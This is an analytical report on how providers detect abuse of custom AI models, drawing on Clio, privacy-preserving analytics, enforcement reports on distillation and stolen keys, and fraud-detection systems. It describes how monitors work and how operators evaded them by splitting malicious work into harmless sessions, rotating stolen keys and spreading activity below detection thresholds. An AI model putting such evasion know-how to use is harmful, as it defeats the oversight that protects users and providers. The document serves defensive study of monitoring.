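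A provider could avoid this by running the method on one custom model at a time. If the model received 10,000 requests and 2,000 of them were scam prompts, the scam prompts should form one or more groups of their own, and a reviewer could compare the group names with the training file. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The results Anthropic published in 2024 exclude all API traffic, and customers normally use custom models through the API. Anthropic runs the safety version on some API traffic, excluding certain customers with zero data retention, but keeps those results internal.

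### What has followed

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method closer to what monitoring a custom model requires. Anthropic built it to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises hundreds of those summaries, typically all from one user, into a report on that user's activity. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but a report on thousands of clicks could reveal a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

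The report cites particular interactions, so a reviewer can check its conclusions without reading everything. Human raters judged 96% of the single-interaction summaries accurate enough for assessing harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour it had found by then was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues also compared the reports' harm ratings with human judgement but didn't publish the results. For a custom model with 1,000 requests a day, the provider might need several such reports daily, plus a summary combining them.

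The research version of Clio, by contrast, has moved towards wider sharing. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR had each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, without being able to read them. Some of the groups of conversations in their results showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic passed the aggregate data to its safety team. The safety team can use such data to learn what sort of abuse to look for, but not to identify the accounts responsible.

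Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that the names of groups often exaggerate harm. The instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. Ordinary legal guidance might therefore appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias is reasonable for a tool that generates leads, but a provider shouldn't suspend a customer because of a group's name.

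Another of its warnings is that two runs on the same data produce different groups, which affects any attempt to measure drift. A provider that regrouped a custom model's traffic every week could see large changes in the mix of topics even if the customer had changed nothing. It would be better to keep the baseline groups and assign new requests to them, with a separate category for requests that don't fit any.

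Before releasing the data, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. They couldn't, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. That will improve privacy but make the research version even less able to show what a single customer is doing.

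*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) concludes that layered protections like Clio's are insufficient without a formal guarantee, and disputes that the audit settled the matter. Kairouz also helped develop Google's alternative, which offers such a guarantee.

### A formal guarantee and what it costs

The guarantee is *differential privacy*. It limits how much any one record can affect the published results. For any possible result:

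probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. The symbol ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. The symbol δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If δ is small enough to ignore, an ε of 1 means one record can make a result at most 2.72 times as likely. An ε of 0.04 allows an increase of about 4%. Systems provide this guarantee by adding random noise to their calculations and limiting how much each record can contribute.

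*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Clio's method with this guarantee. The system adds noise when it locates the centres of the groups and when it counts their members. It skips any group whose noisy count is too low. For each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model then writes the group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

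This removes a lot of detail. The researchers ran the system on a public collection of chats and measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in the private results. With weak privacy (an ε of 10 for the grouping step), the private results had about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the topics. With strong privacy (an ε of 2), they had about 300 groups and covered 8%. An AI judge still preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Because the remaining summaries can read well, a reader may not realize how many topics are missing.

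A later comparison supports this. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked specific questions about a set of public chats and tried to answer them from the private outputs of Urania and their own system, SHIP. At an ε of 1, they got good answers 6% of the time from Urania's output and 63% of the time from SHIP's. The gap was expected, because they designed SHIP for this kind of question, while Urania is for open-ended exploration.

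SHIP also differs in how it handles categories with too few records to pass the privacy threshold. A model can suggest such a category from general knowledge, and the system then estimates how common it is. A provider could probably use this to estimate how common a known type of fraud is without waiting for it to form a large group, though it would not get any names.

More data allows privacy to be protected with less loss of accuracy, because the same amount of noise matters less in a larger total. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total ε to 0.04 or less and still obtained roughly 800 groups, after removing any with fewer than 50 conversations. A large provider can therefore describe common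 uses in some detail under a strict privacy guarantee, but a single custom model rarely has that much traffic.

### Does the guarantee protect a conversation or an account?

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. Liu, Cohen and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also describe their guarantee in terms of individual conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate Google system, already in use, that protects each upload from a device separately. More flexible units of protection were still only planned when the paper was written.

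This matters for heavy users because the protection weakens with each conversation they contribute. If one conversation has an ε of 0.04, then 25 conversations from the same account have an ε of 1, and 1,000 have an ε of 40, which guarantees practically no privacy. So if the guarantee covers only single conversations, a busy custom model could still produce a visible group. An analyst might learn that someone is mass-producing fake debt notices, but the output wouldn't identify the account.

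Protecting the whole account would rule out even that. Suppose a provider publishes a weekly report with an account-level ε of 1 and a negligible δ. If the report would warn of fake debt notices 1% of the time without the abusive customer's data, it can do so at most 2.7% of the time with them. With an ε of 0.04, the limit is just over 1%. Better software can't raise these limits. Finding an abuser requires a result that depends heavily on that one customer, but the guarantee requires the report to look almost the same whether or not any one customer is in the data.

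A larger ε would allow better detection but weaken the privacy guarantee for all customers, including honest ones. The system can't weaken it only for abusers, because it would first have to know who they are.

The conflict applies only to results covered by the differential privacy guarantee. A provider could use differential privacy to calculate a baseline of normal traffic for, say, 500 customer-support models, where no single customer should affect the average much. It could share that baseline widely, even with other providers, which would solve part of the cold start problem for new models. A separate system that only a few staff can access could then compare each custom model's traffic with the baseline, and this comparison could still single out one customer.

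## Enforcement reports: linked accounts found by their behaviour

Some providers publish reports on abuse they have stopped. These reports describe real rather than simulated abusers, and often name the signals that helped expose them. All the cases below involve ordinary models, and many involve groups of accounts controlled by one organisation.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

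*Distillation* is the training of one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Secret distillation by an outsider is a form of the model extraction that Liu and colleagues simulated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three such campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The three campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges.

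Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

The report gives an example of the prompts involved. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and clear reasoning, which any business might want. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic reported four main signals:

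- a very large volume of requests for a few capabilities, such as coding and the use of software tools
- prompts with the same structure, repeated many times
- accounts that acted in step, with coordinated timing
- shared payment methods, network addresses and other infrastructure

The prompts showed that somebody was harvesting answers, and the request metadata helped identify who was responsible. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

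Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts switching together would be much more suspicious than one account switching, because many honest customers also try a new model on its first day. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used the switch as a signal.

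### How little each account may do

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further distillation by seven Chinese companies. For some campaigns it gives both the traffic and the number of accounts, which is enough to estimate the average traffic per account.

| Campaign | Traffic | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own users' requests to Claude | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |
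| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million exchanges | Over 3,500 | About 850 |

Six requests a day is light use for one person. Unless Moonshot spread its traffic very unevenly, a volume alarm such as CUSUM would have been useless on any single account. The topics of the requests wouldn't have helped much either, because these were real questions from people who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. The links between the accounts were probably much better evidence.

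Alibaba's campaign was easier to recognise because it added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A provider that knows such an instruction can search for it. Even so, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July, making this the largest distillation campaign it had measured.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning issued the same month, names six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's September report. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs the agencies recommend looking for, including use around the clock with no idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

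These signs are more useful for personal subscriptions than for custom models. A person has to sleep, but a custom model that answers questions on a shop's website may legitimately run all night. It may also reach its usage limit on the day the shop launches it.

### Office hours in "Peer Review"

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned and reported on that February. The accounts were active during business hours in mainland China, and the prompts were in Chinese. The volume and variety of the requests suggested that people were typing them by hand rather than using a script, and OpenAI believes that several people may have shared one of the accounts.

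These habits alone are not evidence of abuse, since a translation agency in Shanghai could share them. The users' requests were far more incriminating. They asked ChatGPT to polish sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest about human rights in China, and to proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. One account also debugged code for the tool.

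OpenAI used the behaviour to help judge where the accounts came from and how their owners worked, though it doesn't say what first drew its attention to the accounts. Activity at unusual hours can therefore help link accounts or locate their owners, even when it doesn't show what the accounts are for.

### When each message looked harmless

Among the non-distillation cases in Anthropic's September report, the most relevant to custom models is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. Users paid to keep chatting on the apps, which the studio advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

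Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic often catches through its general checks for account abuse.

A custom model trained on flirtatious conversations would have shown no drift either. To discover the fraud, the provider would have had to check what the apps told their users.

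In two other cases, the format of the requests was distinctive. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. His program always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of three or four per account. With so few batches in each account, the repetition would be easy to miss without looking at all 29 together.

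A Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 political posts that would look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template to promote retail brands. A check for the template would have found both kinds of work, but couldn't have distinguished political manipulation from marketing. A repeated template would be an even weaker signal on custom models, where repetition is normal.

Comparing requests can reveal abuse that no single request shows. A French advertising agency used one account to write articles for about 70 fake local news sites. It had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Either version could have been ordinary opinion writing, but the two together, under the names of invented journalists, suggest a business that sells propaganda to whoever pays. A stateful monitor could find such pairs by looking for requests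 for opposing slants on the same source text, though it would also flag a teacher preparing a classroom debate.

Some operators split forbidden work into innocent parts, as in the covert-misuse benchmark. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware broke projects into ordinary web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in Yemen developing missile guidance software also divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests.

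These cases confirm that people use the tactic researchers had simulated. They don't show how often a monitor with memory would catch it, because Anthropic doesn't report which of its systems found the pattern or how many sessions had passed by then.

### Legitimate accounts in the wrong hands

The distillation campaigns relied mainly on fraudulent accounts, but in a case that Microsoft took to court, the accounts belonged to real customers whose API keys had been stolen. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139, which collected exposed credentials from public sources and sold access to the Azure OpenAI Service. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things.

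The details come from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings. According to the complaint, the group wrote software that used stolen keys to send requests through a relay to DALL·E, an ordinary image model, and users produced thousands of harmful images. The victims included several American companies, and the bills and contact details on their accounts were presumably genuine.

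Microsoft discovered the scheme in late July 2024, when it found customers' keys being used to generate prohibited images. It learned only afterwards that the keys were stolen. The complaint doesn't mention any unusual change in the customers' traffic.

Such a change may well have existed. If an accounting firm that had only ever summarised invoices suddenly began generating pictures through an unfamiliar network, even a crude baseline would show it. A baseline might also have exposed three further users, identified only by number in the complaint. They gained access through the same group but don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so a monitor that counts harmful outputs would have missed them.

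Thieves can make the change harder to see. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties with Claude's help. Anthropic reports that the activist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. In a separate case, extortionists used one stolen key for about three weeks. Abuse is harder to detect when the thief's share of the traffic is smaller, as in Liu and colleagues' tests.

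Besides closing accounts, Microsoft sued in December 2024, obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the scheme, and in February 2025 named four defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It was also preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. After the seizure, suspected members of the scheme emailed Microsoft, blaming one another, so the lawsuit also produced leads.

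### What started the investigations

The reports emphasise patterns, but where providers explain how a case began, the first sign of abuse was often something else.

| Case | What first alerted the provider |
|---|---|
| Stolen Azure keys | Prohibited images |
| Grant application for research on a dangerous virus | A request that Anthropic's biology classifier blocked |
| Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators |
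| Political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | Anthropic's "internal detections", with no further detail |
| Peer Review | Not stated |

Links between accounts were often more useful once an investigation had started. The blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through American servers and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. In a Chinese surveillance case, shared infrastructure led investigators from one group of accounts to a second. This fits Khilar's experiment, in which the monitor was much better at extending a known group of accounts than at finding a small one.

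A link can also lead to accounts that look innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for armed drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says that in its weapons-development cases it banned every account it could link to the people responsible, which presumably included those eight. That makes sense if one team controlled all nine, but if the accounts had shared only an office network or a commercial relay, the same policy could have banned eight uninvolved freelancers.

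### How operators adapted and providers responded

The most common reaction to a ban was to open or buy another account. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The operator of the life-science platform returned within days. Some operators also mixed abusive requests with ordinary ones, or moved sensitive work to models with weaker safeguards.

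Others divided their activity between companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe this as a deliberate way to avoid detection at any single point, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider may therefore see only a harmless-looking part of the activity, even if it keeps good records of its own traffic.

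Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all, instead of banning them one at a time. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the programmes that fraudsters most often exploit. When its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it.

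An identity check is a reasonable response to an uncertain signal, because an honest customer can pass it and keep using the service. It is less useful against stolen keys, since the rightful owner would pass too. Some criminals can also pass. One group in Anthropic's report had automated passing the identity checks on other companies' websites and was stockpiling the verified accounts.

Anthropic, OpenAI and others also share *indicators*, details such as network addresses and website names that help another company recognise the same people. In the Kenyan case, for example, OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to an account it might otherwise have missed. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies want this sharing to include cloud companies and the services that resell access to many models.

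The agencies' other advice is riskier. According to Help Net Security, they suggest that providers give suspected distillers less useful answers, or move them to a less capable model, without telling them. This avoids alerting guilty customers, but innocent ones wouldn't know there was a decision to appeal. A business whose custom model suddenly got worse might conclude that its fine-tuning had failed and pay to repeat it.

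### How much weight the reports can bear

The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of abuse happen and that certain signals have helped expose them, but much weaker evidence of how well monitoring works. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found and states that they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but we can't tell from that count how many networks OpenAI missed.

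Growth in the numbers is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three companies in February, then 151 million to Alibaba alone between May and July. Distillation may have increased greatly, Anthropic may have become better at finding it, or quite possibly both.

None of the reports gives a false positive rate. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic was surveying the activity and didn't treat every project as abuse, so the result doesn't measure precision. But it does suggest that flagging accounts for a suspicious affiliation alone would implicate many people doing normal work.

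Outsiders also can't check most of the attributions, and the companies have interests of their own. In its February report, Anthropic uses the distillation campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. China's foreign ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless, according to *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The ministry's denial doesn't rebut particular evidence, but the published reports don't include the account records that would settle the matter.

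None of the cases described here involved a provider detecting abuse of a customer's fine-tuned model from its usage. Such a case would be unlikely at Anthropic, whose list of API features doesn't include fine-tuning. OpenAI and Microsoft do offer it, but Peer Review took place on ChatGPT and the stolen keys were used for DALL·E. The reports may lack such a case because abuse of fine-tuned models is rare, because providers seldom detect it, or because they haven't chosen to publish it.

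Shared payment cards and network addresses should link the owners of custom models just as well as they link other accounts. To get the same custom model on a new account, a banned operator also has to upload the training file again and run another job. The provider can then compare the file with those of models it has already shut down. An exact copy would be easy to recognise, and embeddings might catch a reworded version.

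## Field experience from payment fraud and fake-account detection

Banks and social networks have linked suspicious accounts and reviewed alerts for much longer than AI companies have, and they have published better evidence of how well these methods work. All of that evidence comes from card payments, Facebook Likes and Twitter followers rather than AI. Some of the methods would suit custom models, but others depend on things a model provider rarely has, such as victims who report the abuse.

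### How a card payment becomes an alert

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that a payments company uses every day. It has five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the card's status and the available balance. For online payments this takes a few milliseconds.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent. The real rules are secret, but one might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website.
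3. Once a payment has gone through, scoring rules compare it with the cardholder's history. A purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95 out of 1.
4. A classifier trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud from many details at once, including combinations that no investigator has thought of.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and ask whether they made them.

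The blocking rules work without the cardholder's history and decline payments immediately, so they have to be right nearly every time. The scores can be less certain because a person checks them. They come too late to stop the payment that triggered the alert, but if the cardholder confirms the fraud, the company blocks the card, which prevents further payments.

Investigators can make only so many calls. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that they could check 100 cards a day, and argue that the most useful measure of a detector is therefore how many of those cards turn out to be fraudulent:

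card precision = fraudulent cards found / cards checked

This measure counts each card once, however many fraudulent payments it has, because one phone call settles them all. Precision cannot reach 100% on days when there are fewer fraudulent cards than checks. If criminals are using only 50 cards and investigators find 40 of them in 100 checks, precision is 40%, even though investigators have caught 80% of the fraudulent cards.

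### Labels that arrive late

To train the classifier, the company needs *labels*, records of which payments were fraudulent. Investigators supply some within a day, but only for the few cards they check. Cardholders supply others when they notice a strange charge and dispute it, which can take weeks. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company records it as genuine.

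The investigators' labels are recent but unrepresentative, since they cover only payments that already looked suspicious. The late labels cover all payments, but criminals and honest shoppers may have changed their habits by the time the labels arrive. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested several ways of using the labels on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The table shows average results for 2014–15, with late labels arriving after a week.

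| Labels used to train the classifier | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both kinds mixed together | 25 | 0.91 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| A separate classifier for each kind, with scores averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Correct labels for every recent payment (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |

Mixing the investigators' labels with the far more numerous late labels wasted the investigators' work. Keeping the two apart raised the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 calls from 25 to 37, though the other 63 calls still went to people whose cards were fine.

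The classifier with the worst AUC in the table found more fraud per 100 checks than one with a much better AUC. AUC measures how well a system ranks all payments, but investigators check only the highest-ranked ones. Many experiments on AI monitors also report AUC, so their results should be read with this in mind.

Delayed labels also lowered the yield. The impossible classifier and the one trained on late labels both learned from about a week of payments, but the late labels were a week older, and the second classifier's yield was five cards lower. In a further test, late labels took 15 days to arrive. In 2014–15, a classifier that was never retrained found 23 fraudulent cards per 100, one retrained daily on late labels alone found 24, and the combined system found 38.

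The researchers also tried to correct for the investigators' unrepresentative labels with a standard statistical method that gives less weight to the kinds of case investigators check most often. This reduced the yield from 32 cards to 26. Those cases are the most likely to be fraud, so the correction reduced their influence on the classifier.

### Current losses

The EU's banking regulator put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023 (EBA, 2025). That is still only about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. Fraud on cards issued in the area made up €1.329 billion of this, up 29%.

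Going by the industry's own figures, British banks stopped about 70% by value of unauthorised fraud, meaning payments that the account holder did not approve. Verafin's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of this fraud, and FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) puts 2025 losses from it at £703.4 million. AI companies have published nothing comparable.

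Banks are worse at preventing fraud when the account holder makes the payment. In the European figures, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, mainly because scammers had tricked them into sending the money themselves. Identity checks that work well against card thieves can't stop a payment the account holder has approved. Owners who abuse their own custom models pose a similar problem.

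### Comparing a customer with its peers

A cardholder who spends three times as much as usual in December may simply be buying presents. *Peer-group analysis* allows for this by grouping customers with similar profiles and looking for behaviour that is unusual for the group. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list it among the methods that need no labels, which makes it attractive for custom models. A simple version would be:

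peer score = (this model's change − average change among its peers) / standard deviation of the peers' changes

Suppose traffic to a toy shop's support model rises by 60% in December, while traffic to other shops' support models rises by an average of 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The toy shop's peer score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If the same rise came in March, when the other models' traffic was flat on average with the same standard deviation, the score would be 3. A CUSUM test based only on the shop's own history could flag the rise in both months.

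The provider can also compare a model with similar models instead of with its own past, which works even when the model is new. If 2% of a typical billing model's messages threaten legal action and 40% of a new one's do, someone should read a few of the new model's messages.

Choosing peers to compare a fine-tuned model against is difficult. Millions of people use cards in much the same way, but a model that classifies mineral samples may have no peers. If the provider groups models by the purpose customers declare, a dishonest customer can declare whichever purpose makes its traffic look normal. Grouping models by their training files would be somewhat harder to manipulate.

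### Linking accounts in a graph

Investigators use peer groups to compare customers who are supposed to be independent. To find customers who only pretend to be independent, they draw a *graph*, a network in which lines connect accounts to the things they use or act on. They then look for groups of accounts that share unusually many connections.

In a hypothetical example, five accounts, A to E, each have their own custom model. One person runs A, B and C to produce fake reviews. A marketing agency runs D and E for two honest clients. All five accounts send their requests through a commercial relay that 1,000 customers use.

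| Account | Payment card | Training file | Network | Batches of requests last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | File 1 | Relay | 10 |
| B | Card 1 | File 1 | Relay | 10 |
| C | Card 1 | File 1 | Relay | 10 |
| D | Card 2 | File 2 | Relay | 7 |
| E | Card 2 | File 3 | Relay | 7 |

A rule that linked any accounts with something in common would group all five with the relay's other 995 customers. Three systems from social networks link accounts more selectively.

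### CopyCatch: the same Pages at the same time

Some businesses pay for fake Likes to make their Facebook Pages seem popular. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook ran regularly to find those Likes. The system uses only who liked which Page and when.

CopyCatch looks for *lockstep behaviour*, in which a large enough group of accounts likes the same set of Pages, with all the Likes for any one Page falling within a short period. That period can differ from Page to Page. Facebook keeps its real limits secret, but the researchers use 20 accounts, five Pages and one week as an example. Under those limits, someone with 1,000 fake accounts could use them all on four Pages without being detected, but would have to keep each further Page below 20 Likes a week from those accounts, or about three a day. Waiting six months between customers would not help, because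 the Likes on the first four Pages would still count.

Finding the largest such group exactly is impractical on a network of Facebook's size, so CopyCatch starts from randomly chosen Likes and repeatedly adjusts the time periods and the set of Pages to include more accounts. It also allows accounts that match on most of the Pages but not all. The researchers ran it on as many as 10.4 billion Likes.

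The researchers then investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the system had caught in February 2013, and all 22 involved Likes obtained by deceit. With a sample that small, as many as one in eight of all the groups caught could still be innocent, but this is a good result for a system that does not analyze content.

Only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from stolen passwords, other malware or trickery. So most of the accounts belonged to real people who may not have known what their accounts were doing. Facebook removed some of each account's Likes from the past month and blocked it from liking Pages for the next month. A provider that finds a group of custom models acting together should consider that the owners may be victims, for example because they all installed the same compromised software.

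In the five-account example, the accounts' shared items take the place of Pages. Suppose A, B and C all added card 1 and uploaded file 1 on the same day. A limit of three accounts and two shared items would catch them and leave out D and E. The illustrative limit of 20 accounts would catch none of the five.

### SynchroTrap: repeated actions

CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. Logging in or uploading photos can happen many times a day, and so can sending requests to a model. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, designed a system called SynchroTrap for repeated actions. Two actions match if they involve the same thing, such as a network address or an Instagram account to follow, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The system then calculates how similar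 two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week:

similarity = matching actions / (first account's actions + second account's actions − matching actions)

SynchroTrap links two accounts if their similarity is above a threshold, and groups all accounts connected by a chain of links. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, accounts A, B and C each have ten batches, and two batches match if they use the same relay within the same hour. If A and B have eight matches, their similarity is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. If A and C have seven, theirs is 0.54. B and C have only six, which gives 0.43, but they still end up in the same group because both are linked to A.

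The two honest accounts, D and E, do worse. The agency runs a scheduled job for each client at midnight, so all seven of D's batches match all seven of E's and their similarity is 1, the maximum. The link is correct, since one agency runs both accounts, but it isn't evidence of abuse.

Facebook reduced this risk by discarding small groups. Its security team found that almost all accounts in groups of more than 200 were malicious, and set the threshold there. In August 2013, SynchroTrap caught more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Specialists checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five activities it monitored. Facebook's other detectors had missed at least 70% of these accounts for each activity.

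These excellent results measure precision, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss short bursts of activity, which Facebook left to other systems. An attacker can also spread actions over more time or more network addresses, though this raises costs and limits how much each address can do.

The 200-account threshold would be a serious obstacle to detecting abuse of custom models. The network of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported would have exceeded it, but the man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts would not have. A provider would need a much lower threshold, and would then lose the main protection against false positives.

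### FRAUDAR: resisting camouflage

Fraudsters can also make their accounts look normal by adding honest-looking links. On Twitter, for example, an account that sells its follows can also follow famous singers. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a measure of suspicion that this can't reduce. Adapted to shared cards and files, it is:

density = total weight of the links inside the group / (accounts + shared items in the group)

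weight of a link = 1 / ln(number of accounts that use the item + 5)

Sharing something popular counts for little, because many honest accounts share it too. A link to a card with three users has a weight of 0.48, while a link to the relay, with 1,000 users, has a weight of 0.14. For the five accounts, this gives:

| Group | Density if all links count equally | Density with FRAUDAR's weights |
|---|---|---|
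| A, B and C with card 1 and file 1 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| The same group plus the relay | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| All five accounts and everything they use | 1.36 | 0.52 |

The relay looks like part of the scheme under equal weights but drops out under FRAUDAR's weights. The system looks for the densest group in a large graph by starting with the whole graph and repeatedly removing the account or item that contributes least. It then reports the densest group it passed through, which Hooi and colleagues proved is at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph.

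If A, B and C sign up for ten other popular services to blend in, their density stays at 0.58, because those links lead outside the group. The weights also depend only on how many accounts use an item, not on how many items an account uses. Otherwise, a fraudster could dilute the suspicious links by adding harmless ones.

FRAUDAR was tested on 1.47 billion follows between 41.7 million Twitter accounts, collected in 2009. It found a group of 4,031 accounts that had made 68% of all possible follows to a group of 4,313. To check the result, the researchers mixed samples from both groups with accounts that FRAUDAR had not flagged, and didn't tell the reviewers which were which.

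| Accounts reviewed | Judged fraudulent, or since deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Flagged followers | 57% |
| Flagged accounts that they followed | 40% |
| Unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers | 25% |
| Unflagged accounts chosen at random | 12% |

FRAUDAR clearly found some fraudulent accounts, since many of those it flagged had posted adverts for services that sell followers and almost none of the unflagged ones had. But its precision is far below SynchroTrap's. The reviewers could see only public profiles, and people delete accounts for innocent reasons. A later system, *HoloScope* (2017), uses sudden spikes in activity as well as the graph, and outperformed its competitors on data from the Chinese network Sina Weibo.

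Density resists camouflage, but it doesn't prove abuse. If the agency had three clients, one payment card and one standard training file, its accounts would also score 0.58, so the provider would still have to look at what the models were producing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference is who reports the abuse. Cardholders get a statement that lists every charge, and they have a strong reason to read it because victims of unauthorised fraud get a full refund in more than 98% of cases, according to research by the banking trade body UK Finance cited in FF News. Someone who receives a scam message cannot tell which model wrote it, and the person who had the model write it won't report it.

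A provider therefore can't assume that a custom model is legitimate because nobody has reported it. Suppose 100 custom models are abusive, investigators find ten, and nobody reports the rest. If the provider followed the card companies' rule, it would label the other 90 legitimate after a month. It would then train its next classifier on nine abusive models labelled legitimate for every one labelled abusive, and the classifier would probably get worse at recognising the kinds of abuse that investigators had missed.

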